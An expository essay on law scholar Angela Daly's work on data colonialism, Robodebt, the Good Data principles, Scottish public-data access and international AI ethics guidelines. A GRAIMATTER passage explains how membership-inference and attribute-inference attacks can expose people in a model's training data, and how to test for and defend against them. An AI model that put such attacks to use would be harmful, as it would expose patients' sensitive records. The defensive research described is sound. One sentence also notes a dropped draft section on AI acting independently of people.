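# Angela Daly on AI governance, data and ethics

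## Angela Daly's career and her account of data colonialism in Australia

Angela Daly is a socio-legal scholar of data and digital technologies who studies how law works in society, including where it falls short, as well as what legal texts require. She is Professor of Law at the University of Newcastle in Australia and Visiting Professor at Warwick Law School in England, according to *Angela Daly*, a profile by Open Rights Group, the British digital rights organisation on whose advisory council she sits.

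Daly studied law at Oxford and Paris, then defended her doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence in March 2015. She also advised Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on policy, and worked unpaid for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online. In Australia she held research posts at Swinburne University of Technology and then Queensland University of Technology, and helped to found the campaign group Digital Rights Watch Australia. According to the University of Dundee, she then worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where a 2019 report comparing AI ethics initiatives was produced, and at Strathclyde, before taking a chair in law and technology at Dundee in 2021. She has since left Dundee for Newcastle.

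Daly's doctorate became the book *Private Power, Online Information Flows and EU Law* (2016). She examines four areas where a few companies control the flow of information: Internet provision, search engines, mobile devices with their app stores, and cloud computing. Daly (2017) explains in *Private Power Online* that she judges EU law by "user autonomy", a standard that combines users' economic interests with their fundamental rights, whereas competition law usually looks to consumer welfare. The choice matters because a free search engine can look harmless to consumers while it collects everything they type. She finds gaps in the law in all four areas and blames them partly on neoliberal thinking about regulation. She offers technical workarounds, mostly peer-to-peer tools, but no legal reforms. Patricia Aufderheide, a communication scholar, admired Daly's analysis more than her solutions.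 In her review *Angela Daly, Private Power, Online Information Flows and EU Law*, Aufderheide (2017) objected that users have been slow to protect their own data and that political action matters at least as much as self-help.

### Personal data, binding law and ethics guidelines

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified from it, such as a name, a location trail or a benefit record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs its use and reaches some organisations outside Europe. The GDPR is binding law, so a regulator can fine an organisation that breaks it, and a person can go to court. AI ethics guidelines are published principles for building or using AI, and usually nobody can enforce them. Even enforceable law can go unenforced, and in the best-known of Daly's Australian cases, a government department broke existing law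 for more than four years.

### The North-in-South

That case comes from *(Big) Data and the North-in-South*, an article Daly wrote with the criminologist Monique Mann and published in *Television & New Media* in 2019. In the article, the main holder of power is the state rather than large technology companies.

Mann and Daly start from *Southern Theory*, a 2007 book by the Australian sociologist Raewyn Connell. Connell argued that social science treats ideas from Europe and North America as universal and the rest of the world as a source of raw facts for those ideas to explain. "South" here refers more to a position in a power relationship than to a place on the map. The Big Data from the South Initiative, the research network behind the journal's special issue, shares this view and finds "countless Souths" inside rich countries too.

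Australia is hard to place on any such map. It is wealthy, English-speaking and allied to the United States, but it lies in the southern hemisphere among much poorer neighbours. Mann and Daly call it a "North-in-South". The abstract, reproduced in the law blog post *Big Data South* (2018), also places the divide inside the country. It describes Australia as a British settler colony that still acts as a colonial power towards Indigenous peoples and as an imperial power towards its neighbours in the Asia-Pacific.

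Mann and Daly then turn to data colonialism, the idea that taking data about people and turning it into a commodity continues colonial dispossession. They add that it takes a double form in Australia. Everyone loses control of their data to companies and security agencies, but marginalised groups also face further, harsher data practices that the majority never experiences. This "double data colonialism" is the article's most distinctive claim, and evidence can count against it because it requires these further practices to exist and to fall on particular people.

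### Outward: allies and neighbours

Two of the cases concern Australia's relations with other countries. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It also hosts Pine Gap, a joint American-Australian satellite ground station near Alice Springs, on the land of the Arrernte people. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed Australia's signals intelligence agency targeting the phone of Indonesia's president. Australia collects intelligence on its neighbours as the junior partner in a system led by the United States.

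The Timor-Leste case is blunter. According to a former Australian intelligence officer known publicly only as Witness K, Australian agents bugged the cabinet offices in Dili in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas beneath the Timor Sea. The treaty they signed in 2006 split the revenue from Greater Sunrise, the largest undeveloped field, equally and put off settling a permanent boundary for fifty years. Timor-Leste challenged that treaty after the spying came to light. A new treaty, signed in March 2018, drew a permanent maritime boundary and gave Timor-Leste 70 per cent of the government revenue from Greater Sunrise if the gas is piped to Timor-Leste, or 80 per cent if it is piped to Australia. The increase from the earlier half gives some idea of what was at stake in the original negotiations, though nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the bugging.

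### Inward: Indigenous communities and the camps

In Australia, the argument can draw on a longer history. In *Good Data* (2018), an essay on the blog of the research network BigDataSur, Anna Carlson describes data gathering as an old strategy of colonialism. Administrators counted and classified Indigenous people to make them "legible", and Carlson asks for whom. On this view, modern databases continue a practice that began with registers and files.

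The BasicsCard is the clearest modern example. In 2007 the federal government intervened in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, citing child abuse, and began to set aside part of residents' welfare payments for approved spending. Parliament suspended the Racial Discrimination Act for these measures. The card, introduced in 2008, works only at approved shops, cannot be used for alcohol, tobacco, pornography or gambling, and produces a record of spending.

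Another example is the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, under which police in New South Wales picked out people they thought likely to offend and repeatedly stopped them, searched them and visited their homes, whether or not they had any convictions. Vicki Sentas and Camilla Pandolfini, who studied the plan in 2017, found that it disproportionately affected young people and Aboriginal people. The police later stopped using it on children.

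Mann and Daly also include the camps on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea and on Nauru, where Australia sent asylum seekers who arrived by boat. The location of the camps fits their argument about colonialism well, because a rich state sent people it did not want to two poorer countries that it had once administered. Their argument about data is weaker here, because the main injury to the people in the camps was detention, and a theory of data adds little to an account of that. Control of information did matter, since staff faced up to two years in prison under a 2015 law for disclosing what they saw, and doctors were exempted only later.

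### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the federal government used an automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. More is now known about this case than about the others.

Beach (2026) sets out how Robodebt worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that closed the main class action. The department took a person's income figure from the tax office and spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight. It then compared this with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain the gap, and anyone who didn't was given a debt. The department collected debts by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

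Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, which an average does not show. Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other thirteen fortnights while earning nothing. Averaging the yearly income of $26,000 over twenty-six fortnights gives $1,000 for each, including those in which the person correctly reported zero. If, for simplicity, the benefit is $500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would cut it by $450. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of thirteen fortnights, or $5,850 in all, when the person owes nothing. The error is worst for casual and seasonal workers, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

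Averaging had been used before as an aid to human checking. Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to passages of the later inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Mann and Daly, writing while the scheme was still running, put the new rate at about 20,000 notices a week and the number of people affected at over 200,000. The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

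Their figure for the number of people affected turned out to be too low. According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against approximately 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. It kept using the method even though tribunals repeatedly rejected it and legal advice warned that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt.

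The legal response to Robodebt took seven years. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that one woman's averaged debt was invalid, and the government gave up the method. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement of about $112 million. A Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, followed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry reopened the class action, with a new claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. In June 2026 Beach approved a further $475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people will share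 it.

So Mann and Daly picked a real scandal early, and understated it. Whether they picked a colonial one is a different matter.

### Does "colonialism" explain these cases?

In the Indigenous cases, the colonial account seems to explain something that "discrimination" leaves out. A complaint of discrimination compares one group's treatment with another's, and the natural remedy is equal treatment. In 2010 the government restored the Racial Discrimination Act and extended income management in the Northern Territory to people of all races, on criteria that did not mention race. Most of those on it were still Aboriginal. A lawyer could fairly argue that this was indirect discrimination. But even an even-handed scheme would leave open the question of who had the authority to impose it on Aboriginal communities, which is central to the colonial account. "State surveillance" explains even less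 here, because it describes the technique but not why these communities were subjected to it first.

In 2017 Marcia Langton, an Aboriginal anthropologist and one of Australia's most prominent Indigenous scholars, defended the cashless debit card. This separate and stricter card withheld 80 per cent of a person's payments and was on trial in two regions with large Aboriginal populations. Langton said the trial was working and was vital to communities suffering from alcohol, drugs and gambling. There was little good evidence that it worked. The national auditor reported in 2018 that the evaluation could not show whether social harm had fallen, and Parliament abolished the card in 2022. Her defence still counts against any version of the argument that assumes colonised people all opposed the card. Mann and Daly can rightly reply that some local support is not the same as a community having the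 power to refuse. But their claim then depends on consent and control, which have to be checked place by place, and does not follow from the card's existence alone.

Robodebt fits the idea of data colonialism less well. The government selected people across the whole population because they had received benefits and their records did not match. Indigenous Australians are over-represented among benefit recipients, so they were probably over-represented among the victims, but that is a side effect of poverty. The Royal Commission found a more direct cause in attitudes to welfare. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces passages in which the Commission contrasts two views of welfare, as support that many citizens will need at some time or as a cost to reduce, with recipients seen as a burden. Robodebt came from the second view. The department proposed it and the minister put it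 forward as a budget measure. Stigma against the poor, a savings target and officials who disregarded legal advice are enough to explain what happened, and the same scheme could have arisen in Britain or Denmark.

Espionage and welfare matching are also hard to treat as one thing. The conversations in Dili were secrets between governments, valuable for a single negotiation, and nobody turned them into a commodity. Robodebt used ordinary tax data that the state already held, and its faults were in the arithmetic and the law. Both cases involve a strong party using information against a weaker one, but so does much of government. The two terms in the article's subtitle, "informational imperialism" and "digital colonialism", could offer a repair. If the first covers spying on neighbours and the second covers rule over Indigenous peoples, each is a defensible idea with its own history, though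 Robodebt would fit neither.

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, also write about data colonialism, and say they mean the term literally. For them the colonisers are mainly corporations, which use platforms, devices and data brokers to turn human life into a resource for profit, as earlier colonisers seized land. Everybody is therefore subject to it, in Sydney as much as in a remote Aboriginal town. This account gives a single clear mechanism, which Mann and Daly's lacks. It also explains why Couldry and Mejias doubt that the GDPR can do enough, because the GDPR relies on individual consent and no individual can refuse an entire social order. But their account has little room for Robodebt, where no company profited from the data, and it obscures the difference between a person who sees targeted advertisements and a person whose groceries the state controls.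 Mann and Daly's "double" form is meant to preserve that difference, and on this point theirs is the better theory. Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism*, uses the term in another sense, for American companies' control of software, hardware and networks in the Global South, with South Africa as the example.

Several scholars arrived at similar language in the same year, but the idea was older. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) traces earlier versions of it and shows that digital rights activists in the Global South have been developing and popularising it since about the mid-2010s. Nothias argues that this history helps explain why academics in law, communication, computer science and other fields built similar frameworks at about the same time. It also weakens each framework's claim to originality, including Mann and Daly's, though Daly came to the subject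 as a digital rights campaigner herself. It may also explain why the concept is loose, since activists need a term that covers many grievances, and such a term can work well without separating their causes.

In the narrower part of their argument, which concerns Indigenous peoples, Mann and Daly propose Indigenous data sovereignty as a remedy. This is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves. Mann and Daly concede that it is not yet the norm in Australia.

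## Good data, and its test in public services

By late 2017 Mann and Daly had spent years criticising Australian data practices, in print and as campaigners. They were then working at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane with S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. In the introduction to their book *Good Data* (2019), the three editors write of their "frustration and depression" over this work and admit that they had never offered a positive alternative. They reasoned that if digital data was here to stay, its critics should be able to describe a version worth having.

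The editors began with an invitation-only workshop for academics, activists and people who had built or used data projects they considered good, then put out an open call for chapters. The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published the book in January 2019. It has twenty chapters and is free to download. The editors wanted a fast open access publisher because so much writing on the subject is behind paywalls. They concede that no chapter comes from Africa.

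They left "good" undefined in the call for chapters so that people from different disciplines and cultures could bring their own ideas of it. This gave the book more range, but it put off the difficult question of what "good" means.

### Fifteen principles

In *Principles of 'Good Data'*, Devitt, Mann and Daly drew fifteen principles from the chapters and called them preliminary. They arranged the principles by theme, from challenging colonial practices to everyday data handling. Sorting them by who has to act makes the demands easier to see.

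| Who has to act | What the principles ask of them |
|---|---|
| Governments, companies and researchers that collect data about people | Let those people direct its collection, analysis and use; give individuals and groups access to their own data; let users understand and control their personal data; act fairly, openly and with consent; respect human rights and the natural world |
| Designers of data systems | Provide strong security, anonymity and encryption; respect relationships between people who share data, such as members of a household; state what they mean by "fair"; make data usable and fit for its purpose |
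| Bodies that hold data of public interest | Open it so that citizens can act on it; publish it in a form that others can revise, where appropriate |
| Citizens and activists | Share data communally and take part in governing it; run their own data projects; press for change with "good enough" data; use data to expose and challenge the political and economic order |

Nobody in the table has the job of settling a dispute between the others.

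Data can be accurate without being good in this sense. Robodebt, for example, turned accurate tax records into false debts. In the book's chapter on "good enough data", Miren Gutiérrez argues that imperfect data can still serve justice. Her example is a human rights laboratory at Berkeley that used the Syrian Archive, a collection of material documenting the war, to classify chemical attacks on a Syrian city as evidence of violations of international law.

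A use of data can also be lawful without being good. Parliament suspended the law that stood in the way of income management in the Northern Territory, but that did not make the policy good. Even the GDPR allows organisations to use personal data without consent on five other legal grounds.

"Data for good" programmes, in which companies or volunteers apply data to a worthy cause, come closer. The editors object that the people with the technology usually choose the cause. Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021), in a later book chapter, *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, call such work ad hoc because no process of consultation and oversight ensures that it helps the most vulnerable. One of their examples is DoNotPay, a service that began by writing letters to contest parking fines and might well help people who can neither pay a fine nor draft a legal letter. Their worry about oversight was fair. In 2025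 the US Federal Trade Commission made the company pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one.

### Indigenous data and household electricity

Raymond Lovett, Tahu Kukutai and four other Indigenous scholars wrote the book's chapter on Indigenous data sovereignty. This is a right that belongs to a people, who may need to assert it against the state, whereas digital sovereignty is a state's or region's control over its technology.

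The right also covers things that data protection law leaves out. A diabetes rate for a small town identifies nobody, so the GDPR does not apply to it, yet officials can use that rate to cut a service or justify an intervention. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, an agency that wanted such figures would first need a body the community recognises to agree to the questions, the storage and any later use, and the community could refuse. Since the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada have summed up the idea as ownership, control, access and possession. In 2011 the Yawuru people of Broome, in Western Australia, ran their own household survey to get figures for planning. If the same right had governed the BasicsCard, communities would have decided whether their spending should be recorded.

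Many Australian homes have rooftop solar panels, but when Declan Kuch and seven other energy researchers wrote their manifesto, householders could not get the data on the electricity they produced and used. The manifesto calls for individuals and community energy groups to have that access, so that neighbours could work out, for instance, whether a shared battery would pay for itself. Australia has since granted some of this access. From November 2022, its Consumer Data Right let customers of the largest energy retailers have their usage data sent to accredited businesses. This helps a customer who wants a cheaper tariff more than it helps neighbours who want to plan together.

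Lovett and his co-authors want data to move only once a community agrees, whereas the energy researchers want it to move more freely. Both positions fit the first principle, that the people whom data describes should direct its use. But detailed electricity readings show when a house is empty. If most of the street wants to pool its readings and one household refuses, the principle of communal sharing supports the majority, while the principle of personal control supports the household. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that openness conflicts with privacy, and reply that the distinctions between contexts "should be fairly obvious". They are not obvious here, because the principles support both sides and don't specify who decides between them.

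### Adding power to AI ethics

In their 2021 chapter, Daly and colleagues repeat the familiar complaint that AI ethics guidelines without legal force invite ethics washing. They also complain that guidelines focus repeatedly on privacy, fairness and accountability, which, as the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff observed, are among the values engineers can most easily express mathematically. Guidelines often don't mention uses of AI that should be off limits, political abuse of AI, or its social and environmental harms.

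Daly and her co-authors also argue that an AI system can meet every standard in the guidelines while the organisation that runs it does wrong. Suppose a government uses facial recognition in an offshore detention camp, and the software is secure, well documented and equally accurate for every ethnic group. It would pass a fairness audit, but the audit would not address whether anyone should be in the camp. Daly and her co-authors therefore want to ask who owns a system, who gains from it and whether it should exist at all. Binding law does not guarantee a better answer. They point out that a 2019 presidential order in the United States was binding on federal agencies, but under the policy that followed, the agencies were to reduce regulatory barriers to AI.

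They offer four "pillars" instead of more principles: community, rights, usability and politics. *Principles of Good Data*, a conference paper by Devitt, Mann and Daly (2019), had already regrouped the fifteen principles under the same headings. The chapter's ideal is AI infrastructure that communities control. A community would need storage, data scientists and software, which few besides companies and governments can afford. The authors think the best outcome may require replacing neoliberal capitalism. Meanwhile, they would accept smaller steps through law, technical design, social norms and markets, such as tech workers resisting harmful projects or firms making phones under decent labour conditions.

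This diagnosis is persuasive, and Robodebt supports it, since better documentation would not have given a benefit recipient the power to stop the scheme. It is less convincing as a definition of good data. Under the politics pillar, good data "reveals and challenges the existing political and economic order". If that applies to each dataset, and not just to a society's data practices as a whole, a cancer registry that helps doctors and challenges nobody would seem to fail, which can't be right. A supporter of free markets could also accept most of the other demands and reject this one.

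Daly and her co-authors respond to the objection that people disagree about what is good. They assume a "hybrid" moral theory, in which some values, perhaps tolerance, hold everywhere and others vary between cultures. People then have to judge what is good case by case, and should make a particular effort to consult those who usually go unheard. The theory sensibly explains why people disagree, but consultation only reveals their disagreement, and somebody still has to decide what is good.

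### Who decides in Scotland

Scottish public bodies hold people's health, education, social care and council tax records, and companies ask to use them. The officials responsible told the Scottish Government that they were unsure how to respond. The law permits such access in some circumstances, but this often depends on "public benefit", which the Scottish Government's *Independent Expert Group for the Unlocking the Value of Data Programme report* calls "a complex and contested term". In early 2022 the government appointed Daly to chair a group of unpaid experts on the problem.

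The Independent Expert Group published its final report, *Unlocking the value of data*, in August 2023. Its policy statement is that companies should use public-sector personal data only in ways that deliver public benefit and are in the public interest. Under its seven principles and nineteen recommendations, the government should involve the public throughout and make access simpler. Companies should have to justify each request by its public benefit, and officials should check that benefit over time. The group also wanted "red lines" against access for certain purposes, openness about which companies have access, properly funded oversight, further work on sharing the benefits, and a way to ensure that the public can trust the companies involved.

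Independent Expert Group members noted that in 2022 the data protection regulator reprimanded England's Department for Education for poor checks on a screening company with access to one of the department's databases. The company had used the data to build age checks for online gambling. The group also questioned part of its own brief, asking for more evidence that existing procedures were holding back public benefit.

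The Independent Expert Group wanted far more public involvement than its webinar and two focus groups had achieved, but held that "it is the government's role to be the decision-making body". This comes close to reversing the first good data principle, that the people described by data, rather than those in power, should direct its use. The concession is defensible because an elected government has a claim to make these decisions that a company lacks, and a country of more than five million people cannot reach agreement the way a small community might.

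The group has much less to say about how the government should decide. It left the meaning of "value", and conflicts between values, to democratic debate. Its members could not agree on whether people should be able to opt out, or on who should own intellectual property derived from the data. In an earlier case, from 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The regulator later found that the trust had not fully complied with data protection law. Applying the Scottish principles would have exposed the legal failings and the lack of openness. But suppose the trust had told every patient and had a sound legal basis, and a tenth of the patients had still objected. "Public benefit" would favour the app, while "do no harm" might favour the objectors, whose records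 would be used anyway if they could not opt out.

In *Independent Expert Group delivers Unlocking the Value of Data report*, a blog post at the end of the work, Daly (2023) wrote that she had sought consensus for the sake of credibility, although her own views diverged "a little" from unspecified parts of the report.

The government published its response in January 2025, according to HTN's *New report offers recommendations to unlock value* (2025). It accepted that public benefit should be the main reason for access, whoever requests it, and promised to apply the group's principles in trial cases. The public would help define "benefit" and "harm" case by case. Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers use public data, would write the working framework that Daly's group had not managed to produce. The government would also explore a pilot scheme for sharing the benefits when companies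 use NHS data.

The Scottish Government was less receptive to firm limits. Instead of a list of forbidden purposes, it pointed to its existing Public Benefit and Privacy Panels, in which experts and members of the public examine requests. It declined to add a test of whether a company is trustworthy, because the framework it follows accredits individual researchers. The panels do give Scotland somebody to decide particular cases, which the good data principles do not. But without a list of forbidden purposes to bind it, a panel can approve next year what it refused this year. Futurescot reported that a separate Scottish public panel on data use wanted an independent body to oversee decisions and hold organisations to account.

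### Models that reveal their training data

In Britain, researchers usually study confidential records inside trusted research environments, secure systems that the records never leave. Staff check results before releasing them, and would block a table if one of its cells described a single patient. A trained AI model is harder to check because it may consist of millions of numbers that a person can't interpret. In the 2022 project *GRAIMATTER*, Jefferson, Cole and colleagues, including Daly, studied how to release such models safely.

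Some models store their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by comparing them with the records of earlier patients, so anyone who receives the model also receives those records.

Other models expose people through their outputs. A model often fits the examples it trained on better than new ones, and is more confident about them. In an attack called membership inference, someone who already knows a person's details enters them and uses the model's confidence to judge whether that person was in the training data. Suppose the confidence exceeds 95 per cent for 80 per cent of the patients in the training data, but for only 20 per cent of other people. If half the people the attacker tests were in the data, a person who scores above 95 per cent has an 80 per cent chance of having been in it. If only one in a hundred was, the chance is about 4 per cent,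 so the danger depends heavily on what the attacker knows beforehand. Membership inference can do serious harm when, for example, everyone in the training data attended an HIV clinic. In a related attack, the attacker knows all but one detail about a person, tries each possible value for it and keeps the one that fits the model best.

Software released with the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* simulates attacks on a model so that staff can test it before release. Researchers can also choose settings that stop a model from memorising individuals, or add random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. A stricter option is to keep the model inside the secure system and let outsiders send it only a limited number of queries, under contracts that forbid attempts to identify anyone. Members of the public helped shape the project's recommendations, according to GRAIMATTER (2022).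 The work has continued, and the University of Dundee's *RELEASE-AI* page lists a 2023 tool for semi-automated checking of research outputs and a new framework for AI risks, dated October 2025.

Adding noise to protect personal data makes a model less accurate, often most of all for small groups such as people with rare diseases, because they have few records to outweigh the noise. Two good data principles, fitness for purpose and control over personal data, therefore conflict. A simulated attack can measure the privacy risk, but someone still has to choose how much is acceptable.

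The controls also don't affect who profits. The Independent Expert Group cited a 2021 *Financial Times* investigation that found that companies often shared or sold insights from English NHS data, and that some buyers used them to price products for sale back to the NHS. A model that passed every privacy test could still be part of this trade.

### AI in the NHS

*Beyond techno-optimism* (Morley, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *British Journal of General Practice*, reviews a decade of government papers on AI. Daly is one of its five authors. About every two years since 2015, the government has promised in these papers that Britain would lead the world in AI and that the NHS would be among the main beneficiaries. Morley and her co-authors accept that AI could save staff time and shorten waits for results. They object that the NHS still has no comprehensive plan to take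 AI from development into use, although it must deal with intricate regulation, fragmented governance, old computer systems and very sensitive data. They also think caution about private partnerships is justified. The Scottish programme, by contrast, began by treating officials' caution as a problem to solve.

The Health Foundation, a British health charity, also found that the NHS lacked an overarching strategy for AI. Even so, 28 per cent of more than 2,100 general practitioners surveyed used AI tools for their work, and 11 per cent used tools they had found for themselves, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. Practices in deprived areas were less likely to provide AI tools. This would trouble the *Good Data* editors most, since they judge AI chiefly by whether it gives more power to people who have little.

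Medicine already has a way of deciding such things. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS*, a comment on a £10 billion NHS technology programme, notes that a new drug needs regulatory approval and then an assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and that doctors expect randomised trials before they adopt it widely. This makes clear who decides and on what evidence. An AI tool built on patient records would need a further step, because NICE weighs health gains against cost and does not consider whether patients were willing to let a company use their data.

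## Comparing AI ethics initiatives across countries

When *Good Data* came out in January 2019, Daly was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where she had a university grant to study how major powers were handling AI, law and ethics. Governments and companies were publishing many AI ethics guidelines, and she and seven co-authors set out to compare them. Her co-authors included Mann, Hagendorff, the Indian lawyer Vidushi Marda and Ben Wagner, who studied technology and human rights in Vienna.

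In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues covered China, the EU, India and the United States, with shorter profiles of Australia, Germany, Austria and Britain. They chose these places because they already knew them. They acknowledged leaving out Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Russia, as well as Indigenous views of AI. The gap is awkward for Daly and Mann, whose article on the North-in-South starts by objecting that ideas from rich countries are treated as universal. The paper covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as recognising faces.

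Daly, Hagendorff and their colleagues released the report on 28 June 2019 as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. Seven of them then revised it for *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, a book that Cambridge University Press published in 2021. The revised version, *AI, Governance and Ethics*, extends the account to mid-2020, omits Austria and Britain, and concentrates on whether anyone could enforce what governments had promised.

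### What governments were promising

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of 36 mostly rich countries, published principles for AI. In June ministers from the G20, which also includes China and Russia, agreed on a set derived from them. Rival powers could evidently agree on principles within weeks, but these principles were not binding. In 2018 the United States and Russia had been among the states that blocked other countries' attempt to open formal talks on governing or prohibiting fully autonomous weapons.

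In February 2019, President Trump issued a binding order that pushed US agencies towards less regulation. In January 2020, the White House published draft guidance telling agencies that they "must avoid a precautionary approach" to AI.

India had neither AI principles nor a data protection law. Its 2018 national strategy presented the country as a possible "garage" for AI applications. In July 2019 the Home Ministry announced a nationwide facial recognition system without any legal basis, and in early 2020 the Home Minister said the technology had identified more than a thousand "rioters". Marda and her co-authors argue that the system fails the Supreme Court's test, which requires any intrusion on privacy to be necessary and proportionate.

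Germany planned to spend €3 billion on AI, and justified the spending almost entirely by the need to keep up with the United States and China. It also wanted "AI Made in Germany" to become a global brand for trustworthy systems that respect privacy, which made ethics partly a selling point. Austria hoped that Vienna would host a European AI ethics authority, but members of its government were openly interested in pooling citizens' data and selling it to the highest bidder, in evident conflict with the GDPR.

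The British government described its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a world first, although Germany had a similar body. By mid-2019 the centre had produced nothing of substance. A parliamentary committee, aware that Britain could not match American or Chinese investment, had suggested that the country lead on ethics instead and hold a global summit by the end of 2019, but Britain did not hold one until November 2023.

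The Australian case is the closest to Daly's earlier work. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper funded by the federal government, proposed eight principles. An AI system should generate net benefits, do no harm, comply with the law, protect privacy, be fair, be transparent and explainable, be open to challenge, and have identifiable people accountable for it. The paper came from Data61, a part of the national science agency that was itself developing AI for the government. Daly and her co-authors find it odd to list legal compliance as an ethical principle, since people have to obey the law anyway and the law may be unethical.

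Robodebt was still running while the government consulted the public on this list. The scheme was unlawful and hard to challenge, so it would have failed at least two of the eight principles. The government published its final list in November 2019 and dropped the principle of legal compliance. The principles were voluntary, and according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*, the companies that agreed to test them included Telstra, Microsoft and two large banks. A court case, not the principles, ended Robodebt's method that same month.

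### The Expert Group's red lines

Ethics washing means making non-binding ethical statements for show while continuing unethical practices. Wagner (2018), one of Daly's co-authors, had already given an example in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. He described a conference at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the legal failings over the Royal Free records.

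The main example in the 2019 report is the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members the European Commission chose to write its ethics guidelines. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies. Members from lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations for consumer protection and civil rights.

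Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term. The guidelines published in April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and instead describe "concerns" and "tensions" for developers to weigh.

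Metzinger called this ethics washing, by which he meant that companies keep an ethical debate going to postpone or prevent regulation. In his newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also thought they were the best in the world, because the United States and China had nothing comparable.

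There is some evidence that the work on ethics delayed the work on law. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of legislation because it feared that the guidelines would be late. This doesn't prove that anyone planned the delay. Industry was not behind every cut, either. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including the chance that AI systems might one day act independently of people. Two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, and only a footnote remained.

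Supporters of the guidelines pointed to the next stage, in which companies and public bodies would try them out. Renda (2019), another member of the group, argued in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* that this stage set the guidelines apart from earlier lists of principles. The head of DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby in Brussels, also praised the plan in *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). A trial is a good way to find out whether a developer can follow a requirement, but it can't settle whether governments should score their citizens.

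Some of the red lines came back in June 2019, in the group's recommendations to policymakers. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists a ban on mass scoring and a call to define red lines. ALLAI's founders include members of the group. Daly and her co-authors concede that this may weaken the charge of ethics washing, but still think it significant that the words had been left out of the guidelines. The omission may have been innocent, since the guidelines addressed developers and only legislators can ban anything, but the guidelines could still have named what developers should refuse to build.

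In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights group Access Now applauded the recommendations' limits but complained that their overriding aim was to get AI into use as fast as possible. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, objected that the recommendations neglected power and infrastructure. Daly, Devitt and Mann later made a similar complaint about AI ethics in general.

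### Who sets the rules

At the end of the 2019 report, Daly and her co-authors compare the countries and find much the same principles almost everywhere, especially transparency, explainability, accountability and privacy. They warn that shared words may hide different cultural, legal and philosophical understandings, and leave the matter for future work. Their revised chapter repeats the warning but does not explore those differences, so it still compares documents more than ideas.

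Almost none of these documents are legally binding. The authors worry that firms will go "jurisdiction shopping", moving research to countries with lax principles or none, and say this may already be happening. They name no firm that has done so, though Austria's data sale and India's garage suggest that some governments would welcome the work. But a company has little reason to go abroad to escape principles it can ignore at home, so the worry makes more sense for binding laws. Companies also argue against such laws by threatening to leave, which is a reason to ask for examples before accepting that argument.

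Daly and her co-authors also ask whether AI governance will follow a "might is right" approach, in which a few large powers set the rules for everybody. The GDPR already reached organisations outside Europe, the US Department of Defense promised to share its ethical guidelines with other nations, and in 2020 the European Commission said that it would "strive to export its values across the world". Australia seemed to be following others, as its proposed principles resembled those of other Western countries and its discussion paper relied largely on foreign case studies. In a later talk, outlined in the University of Aberdeen's *AI, Ethics and Global Governance*, Daly asked whether the large powers were themselves engaged in ethics washing by setting non-binding standards that differed from what their own governments did.

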